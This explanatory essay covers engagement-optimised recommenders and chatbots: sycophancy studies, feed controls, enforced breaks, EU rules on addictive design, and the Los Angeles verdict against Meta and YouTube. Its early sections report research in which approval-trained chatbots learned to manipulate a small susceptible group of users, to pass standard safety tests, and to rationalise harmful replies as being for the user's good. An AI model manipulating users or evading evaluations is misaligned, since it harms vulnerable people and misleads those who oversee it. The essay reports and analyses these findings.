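Encouraging everybody would badly hurt the company's ratings, but encouraging only targeted users raises approval by 1.7%. In an A/B test, this gain would look like an improvement in personalisation. The same incentive led the simulated news recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study to polarise only the users whose opinions it could change.

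Adding safety training and filtering out bad examples helped in some settings, but in others the model ended up with subtler harmful behaviour, or did better on safety tests without behaving much better towards the susceptible users. Its written reasoning was not a dependable check, because the model nearly always justified the harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

A myopic reward was enough to produce manipulation. Conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two exchanges. Exploratory training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour markedly worse, but Williams and colleagues expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

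The main objection is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers acknowledge that one of their setups, in which taking a harmful action leads to a good experience and better ratings, is unrealistic. The experiments therefore cannot show how often training on real users' thumbs ratings leads to manipulation. The 2% result weakens the objection, because manipulation would require only a small minority of users to reward bad advice in a way that the model can detect. The results also held for larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2.

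### How strongly people reward agreement

Whether approval favours flattery in practice depends on how people react to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. As a group, the 11 language models they tested endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

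They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half were randomly assigned a sycophantic version, and the others a version that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic version left people about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

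The effects on people's judgement were larger in the two other experiments, in which they imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

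These results weaken the case for replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a question about future use, as some companies hope to do. The study included a question similar to Meta's survey question about how likely viewers were to return for similar videos. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on it, so a system rewarded for such answers would have learned to agree with people.

But the experiments compare approval with disapproval, not with balanced advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People might like a fair-minded adviser as much as a flattering one. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants answered right after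 a single session, so the experiments don't show whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question the claim that people generally prefer agreement. Their research comes from Meta, which itself develops chatbots. They examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In one, made up of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote for the better of two answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where users were right, and the researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when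 the user's claim called for correction or qualification.

When users made unfounded claims about moral questions or their relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose above its average to 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters most resemble ChatGPT users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Users may well reward flattery in their immediate reactions to personal advice, even if people do not necessarily reward it in general.

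Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that using a language model instead of people as the judge does not remove the problem. They asked a language model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite qualities. The difference grew throughout training but was modest, and the researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to produce it. Qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

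Personalisation had a larger effect, without any further training. The researchers gave 14 models a paragraph about an invented user, followed by a message from that user which invited agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had noticed a similar problem with ChatGPT's memory in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Rewarding approval is thus one of several causes of sycophancy, and a chatbot trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could still agree too readily with users it has information about.

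Simply training a model to resist its users is not a good remedy for sycophancy, because the user is sometimes right and the model should then change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if it can also no longer learn from valid corrections, although the paper's experiments with such suppression are preliminary.

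### Companions, reliance and regret

People use companion chatbots for company, whereas general-purpose assistants have uses apart from the conversation itself. Some developers of companion chatbots have openly optimised engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes an early system for the companion app Chai. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signals from users' behaviour, had the chatbot draft several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. These gains are far larger than the fractions of a percent typical of mature feeds, but they measure only how much people used the chatbot, not whether they were glad of the company.

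Researchers have begun to measure chatbots' effects on users' wellbeing directly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a randomised trial that compared an engaging voice chatbot with a neutral voice and a text version. It also compared personal conversations with other tasks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the trial used standard questionnaires on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). These questionnaires are a much closer measure of long-run satisfaction than a count of visits. However, the trial varied the style and topic of conversations, not the reward used in training, so it cannot isolate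 the effect of training a chatbot on approval.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to identify conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It classified 0.076% of conversations as severe cases, which would amount to about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The rate is uncertain because the researchers mainly checked whether the model's ratings came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for counting rare events.

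These distortions arose most often from sycophantic agreement, and much less often from invented facts. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a suspicion, got it and built a larger theory on it. Most of these conversations escalated. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for the kinds of harm the study examined, which is direct evidence against using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the main reward for such conversations.

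Surveying users later about their satisfaction would catch only some of this harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the chatbot, then immediately regretted it and told the chatbot that the words were not their own. But most of those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship, still held the belief and expressed no regret. They might have rated the conversation as very valuable. Long-run satisfaction is therefore an incomplete standard for advice, because people can be satisfied with advice only because it misled them.

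Some users notice flattery and dislike it. In comments collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people said they had stopped having conversations with the chatbot and now used it only for practical tasks. Many suspected that the company had made it flattering on purpose to keep them engaged. One wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". A company that measures retention would weigh the users who withdraw against those who accept the flattery when deciding whether to reduce it, and the result may have little to do with which group is better off.

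### What laboratories say they optimise

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. This rejects session length as a target more clearly than most descriptions of feeds do.

In the same statement, OpenAI treats retention as a measure of success. It pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people who get real help to keep subscribing. Netflix uses similar reasoning, and the same objection applies, since people can keep returning without being better off. OpenAI also wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked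 the answer in the moment". It did not explain in the statement what the new measures are or how much weight they have in training.

Outsiders can check some of the results of this training, but they can't see which signals a company rewards, how it weights them or what its A/B tests show. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without personal profiles, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so developers can evidently keep it very low. But public tests can miss harm that affects few people. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on the model that had learned to target 2% of users, its scores did not differ from those of the original model.

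## User controls, enforced breaks and legal limits

Outsiders can't set the reward that a company trains its recommender to maximize, but they can limit what the recommender does to increase that reward. Users can press a button or choose a different ranking, designers can build stopping points into an app, and governments can require companies to offer such options.

### Buttons for seeing less

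Most large video apps let users report that they did not want a recommendation. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's versions of this control with more than 20,000 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos, compared with the control group:

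| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos would still see 89 after pressing "not interested". YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is partly reasonable, since someone who rejects one football video may have disliked only the presenter. But it doesn't explain why YouTube offers no control that works for people who do want to avoid a topic.

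A button can also fail because other signals outweigh it. Suppose a recommender gives a topic one point for each second of viewing and subtracts 20 points for each press of "not interested". A woman recovering from an eating disorder lingers on five diet videos for 30 seconds each, then presses "not interested" on one of them. The topic still has 150 − 20 = 130 points, so she will see more diet videos. A larger penalty would help her, but a careless press would then lower a topic's score too much.

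### Feeds built from values and interviews

Rejecting one item at a time is a slow way to describe a good feed. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose which values their feed should promote. The method uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, among them caring, achievement and novelty. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system ranks posts by a weighted sum:

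score = Σ w_v · e_v

Here e_v is how strongly the post expresses value v, and w_v is the weight the user gives that value. A negative weight moves posts that express the value lower in the feed. If a user sets caring to 1 and novelty to −0.5, a post about neighbours rebuilding a burnt barn (caring 0.9, novelty 0.2) scores 0.8. A post about a motorbike stunt (caring 0, novelty 0.9) scores −0.45.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed in its original order and ranked by their values, without being told which was which. They could tell the two apart, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. The two orders were nearly unrelated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). At that level, two rankings agree on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time.

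These controls clearly change the feed, but people who recognise their values in a feed may not be glad to have read it. The woman might find a feed full of caring posts dull after a week. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge that platforms or governments could use the method to impose values on people.

Weights for 19 values still miss much of what people care about. People can give more detail by describing their ideal feed in their own words, but they tend to leave out important points. A man who asks for "funny posts" may not consider how much sarcasm he wants until he sees too much of it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the "articulation gap" and try to close it with an interview. The user answers a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and finally the qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome.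 The model also suggests examples the user may not have thought of.

The researchers asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they wanted. They then randomly assigned each person either to the interview or to revising the description on their own, with instructions similar to the interviewer's. Another part of the system used the descriptions to select and rank posts from Bluesky.

After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly, so a second attempt alone was not enough to produce a feed that people clearly preferred. The interview also gave people more posts they wanted and fewer they didn't, without significantly adding to their effort or frustration.

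These results support asking people better questions, but they come from comparing the new feed with each participant's own first attempt. They do not show whether participants would prefer the new feed to a platform's personalised ranking, or still like it after a month. An interview can also record only what people want when they answer, which may change.

### Why most people keep the default

Bluesky users can already choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Popowski and colleagues see the articulation gap as a major reason custom feeds are not more widespread, even though building them is now technically feasible. They argue that a feed built from a vague description contains too many unwanted posts to be worth using. Feedback buttons that have little effect probably discourage people too, since someone who has pressed "not interested" ten times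 without seeing a difference has little reason to press it again.

Many people also say they want personalisation. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* describes a 2025 survey that covered six countries and more than 6,000 people. Only about a fifth of them said that, given the choice, they would turn personalised recommendations off. Respondents may, however, have been comparing personalisation with a dull alternative rather than with a better personalised feed.

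Users without a firm preference tend to keep the default setting. Suppose 20% of users would switch personalisation off if it were on, 30% would switch it on if it were off, and the other half would keep whatever setting they found. Then 20% of users end up without personalisation if it is on by default, and 70% do if it is off by default. Neither result shows which feed the undecided half would be happier with, so neither a company nor critics who favour the opposite default can prove their case by pointing out that few people change the setting.

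### Autoplay, endless scrolling and breaks

Interface changes can work without offering a choice of ranking. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* explains the argument for them by pointing out that an endless feed has no stopping point like the last page of a printed newspaper. With autoplay, a viewer has to act to prevent the next video from starting.

In the two-selves model, removing autoplay would lower p, the chance that the user continues to another item on impulse. With the earlier numbers, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the average visit's value to the user from 1.5 to 2.2 but shorten the visit from 6 items to 5.3, reducing the company's engagement by about a tenth.

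Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Switching it off significantly reduced average daily viewing and session length. This is evidence that autoplay keeps people watching. The fall in viewing does not by itself show that people were better off, because some may have wanted the next episode and found it less convenient to start.

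A prompt to take a break is a weaker measure because the user can dismiss it. TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers, for example, lets them continue by entering a passcode. According to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok and reported by NPR in 2024, the tool reduced average use in a test only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok said the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context. If the figures are right, nearly everyone who reached the limit kept watching.

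Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose choosing the frequency of breaks for each user instead of setting the same limit for everyone. They model engagement with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. More rabbits allow foxes to multiply, but more foxes then reduce the number of rabbits. Similarly, watching videos depends on a person's interest and can also wear it out. Breaks interrupt this process, and an algorithm learns from users' behaviour which frequency of breaks should lead to the highest long-run engagement.

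For example, suppose a man who never gets a break eventually tires of the app and watches 30 videos a week. If the app interrupts him after every tenth video, he settles at 38, and if it interrupts him after every third, at 25. The system would schedule a break after every tenth video. But if a woman watches 60 videos a week without breaks and 54 with them, it would schedule none, even if she wishes she watched only 20. The method could prevent burn-out, but because it maximizes long-run engagement, it doesn't help heavy users who regret their viewing and keep coming back. Saig and Rosenfeld tested it on partly synthetic data, not on a live app.

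Limits that users set themselves reflect their own goals. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, any change to a daily limit took effect only the next day, so decisions made in advance took priority over impulses in the moment. Access to these limits reduced use of the targeted apps by 16%, or 22 minutes a day, over twelve weeks. That is far more than TikTok's 1.5 minutes, but the comparison isn't fair because the participants were adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use and chose their own limits. Such tools can help people who know they have a problem, but only if they look for a solution and open the settings.

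### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A list of the newest posts from followed accounts would comply, as would a list of the most popular videos in a country.

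The rule lets users opt out of personalised ranking, but platforms can keep the personalised feed as the default, and the alternative does not have to be good. In the experiments on Twitter and X, a chronological feed did not clearly leave users better off than the engagement ranking did. A feed that predicted what people would value on reflection might serve them better than either, but it would probably need to profile them.

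The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission is using this duty to challenge what it calls addictive design. Tech Policy Press' *How have platforms addressed addictive design under the DSA* points out that the term still lacks a precise definition. It treats addictive design as a property of the whole service, in which interface features, user data and algorithms together keep people engaged for as long as possible. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), takes a similar view. No single technique, such as endless scrolling, is necessarily unlawful, but a combination can keep users on a service at the expense of their interests.

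### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it published preliminary findings on the app's addictive design, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services*, 2026). These findings are formal allegations, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

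IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports the Commission's allegation that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use when assessing risks, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok logs both, and both could increase the reward of a recommender trained for retention. The Commission also considers TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because they are easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

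TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and pointed to its screen-time controls and other tools, according to Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026). The disagreement is about whether these tools change what people do, and TikTok could help settle it by publishing tests of their effects.

On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued separate preliminary findings on what TikTok's For You feed recommends once it has learned a user's interests. It alleges that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok* explains that users who repeatedly watch or like videos about weight loss get more of them, because the system treats both actions as signs of interest. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*,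 the Commission also believes the algorithm still puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. It also suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. Regulators rarely come this close to specifying a recommender's reward. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The company says users have direct and intuitive control over what they see.

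If TikTok stopped using viewing time as a reward, its recommender would no longer treat a horrified pause as a request for more. But it would need another reward. If it used likes, someone who often likes weight-loss videos would still get more of them, and if it used shares or comments, creators would have a reason to provoke people, as publishers did on Facebook. TikTok would also lose information about people who never press a button. The change would therefore help most if TikTok replaced viewing time with surveys or controls that strongly affect recommendations, rather than with another measure of engagement.

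Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. By mid-November, the Commission had not made a final decision against TikTok on addictive design or on the For You feed. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### A right to switch features off

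The Commission proposed a more direct rule on 11 November 2026. Its draft Digital Fairness Act would let consumers switch off four kinds of feature in services whose design foreseeably encourages compulsive or excessive use, according to The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*:

- autoplay and continuous content without pauses
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using the service at set intervals, such as daily streaks
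- features that simulate a personal relationship

According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026), the last item would cover insistent messages from a chatbot that poses as a friend. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would impose stricter rules for minors on social networks, video platforms and companion chatbots.

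The draft does not require proof that a company intended to make people use its service compulsively. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll told Euronews that companies would deny designing for addiction and say they were only optimising engagement. That defence might not help them under the draft. The National Law Review notes that a company's own data may decide the question, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. The routine A/B tests behind most feeds could therefore be used as evidence against the companies that ran them.

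Some critics think the proposal is too weak because the features would stay on until a user turned them off. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected that hiding an "off" switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Her group wants the features to be off unless users explicitly consent, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default. The reported test of TikTok's 60-minute limit supports her objection somewhat, since average use barely fell when teenagers could choose to continue. The case for removing personalisation from every feed is weaker, because many people prefer personalised recommendations.

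The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, argues that the proposal goes too far because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and its definition could apply to any engaging book or television series. The point about terminology is fair, and the draft does not specify when use becomes excessive. But a right to switch off autoplay doesn't depend on a diagnosis, since people can regret how they spend their time without having a disorder, and many participants in the self-control experiment chose to limit their own use.

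The Netflix and TikTok tests measured how long people watched, so they do not show whether an off switch would leave people more satisfied. To judge the measures in the draft, a regulator would also need to know how people felt about their use some months later. On the day of the proposal, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Addictive online design* (2026), which reviews design features, their psychological mechanisms, the risks to wellbeing and the effectiveness of policy measures. It also covers the latest findings and the gaps and debates in the evidence.

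Australia has proposed requiring social media companies to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations and see a feed focused on friends, family and pages they follow. The initiative is called "my feed, my way". Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University, told the news agency AFP that people who switch may find the new feed "quieter than the one they left". Some users may want that, but others could miss the interesting videos and switch back within a day, and the proposal would not improve the recommender they return to.

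### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have gone further than European regulators. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligently designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, Dagens PS reports. Her lawyers blamed features including endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications for her compulsive use and emotional harm. TikTok had settled before the trial, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

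The jury voted ten to two and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%. Half of the award was compensation and half punitive damages, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google for Social Media*, published by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents plaintiffs.

Both companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. They argued that the First Amendment protects their right to carry lawful speech and that Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. Kuhl rejected these arguments in June. She wrote, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices and that substantial evidence showed that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless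 of any of the content". Meta called the legal theory an attempt to get around both laws. Both companies had appealed by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court may still overturn the judgment.

The jury found the companies negligent towards one person, who started using the platforms as a child. The verdict doesn't establish that engagement ranking harms users in general, and it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations from that of notifications or endless scrolling. Kuhl's distinction between design and content is particularly hard to apply to a recommender, whose design consists of choosing content.

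Meta's $4.2 million share of the award equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. The pending cases matter more. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports over 3,300 in California's state courts against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and another 2,400 in federal court. A $6 million award in every case would total about $34 billion. The companies won't owe that much, since the cases differ and many may fail or settle, but even a fraction of it could make them reconsider features that keep people watching.

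In an August 2026 settlement with 29 American states, Meta agreed to set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to Dagens PS. How much this reduces their use will depend partly on how easily they can change the setting.
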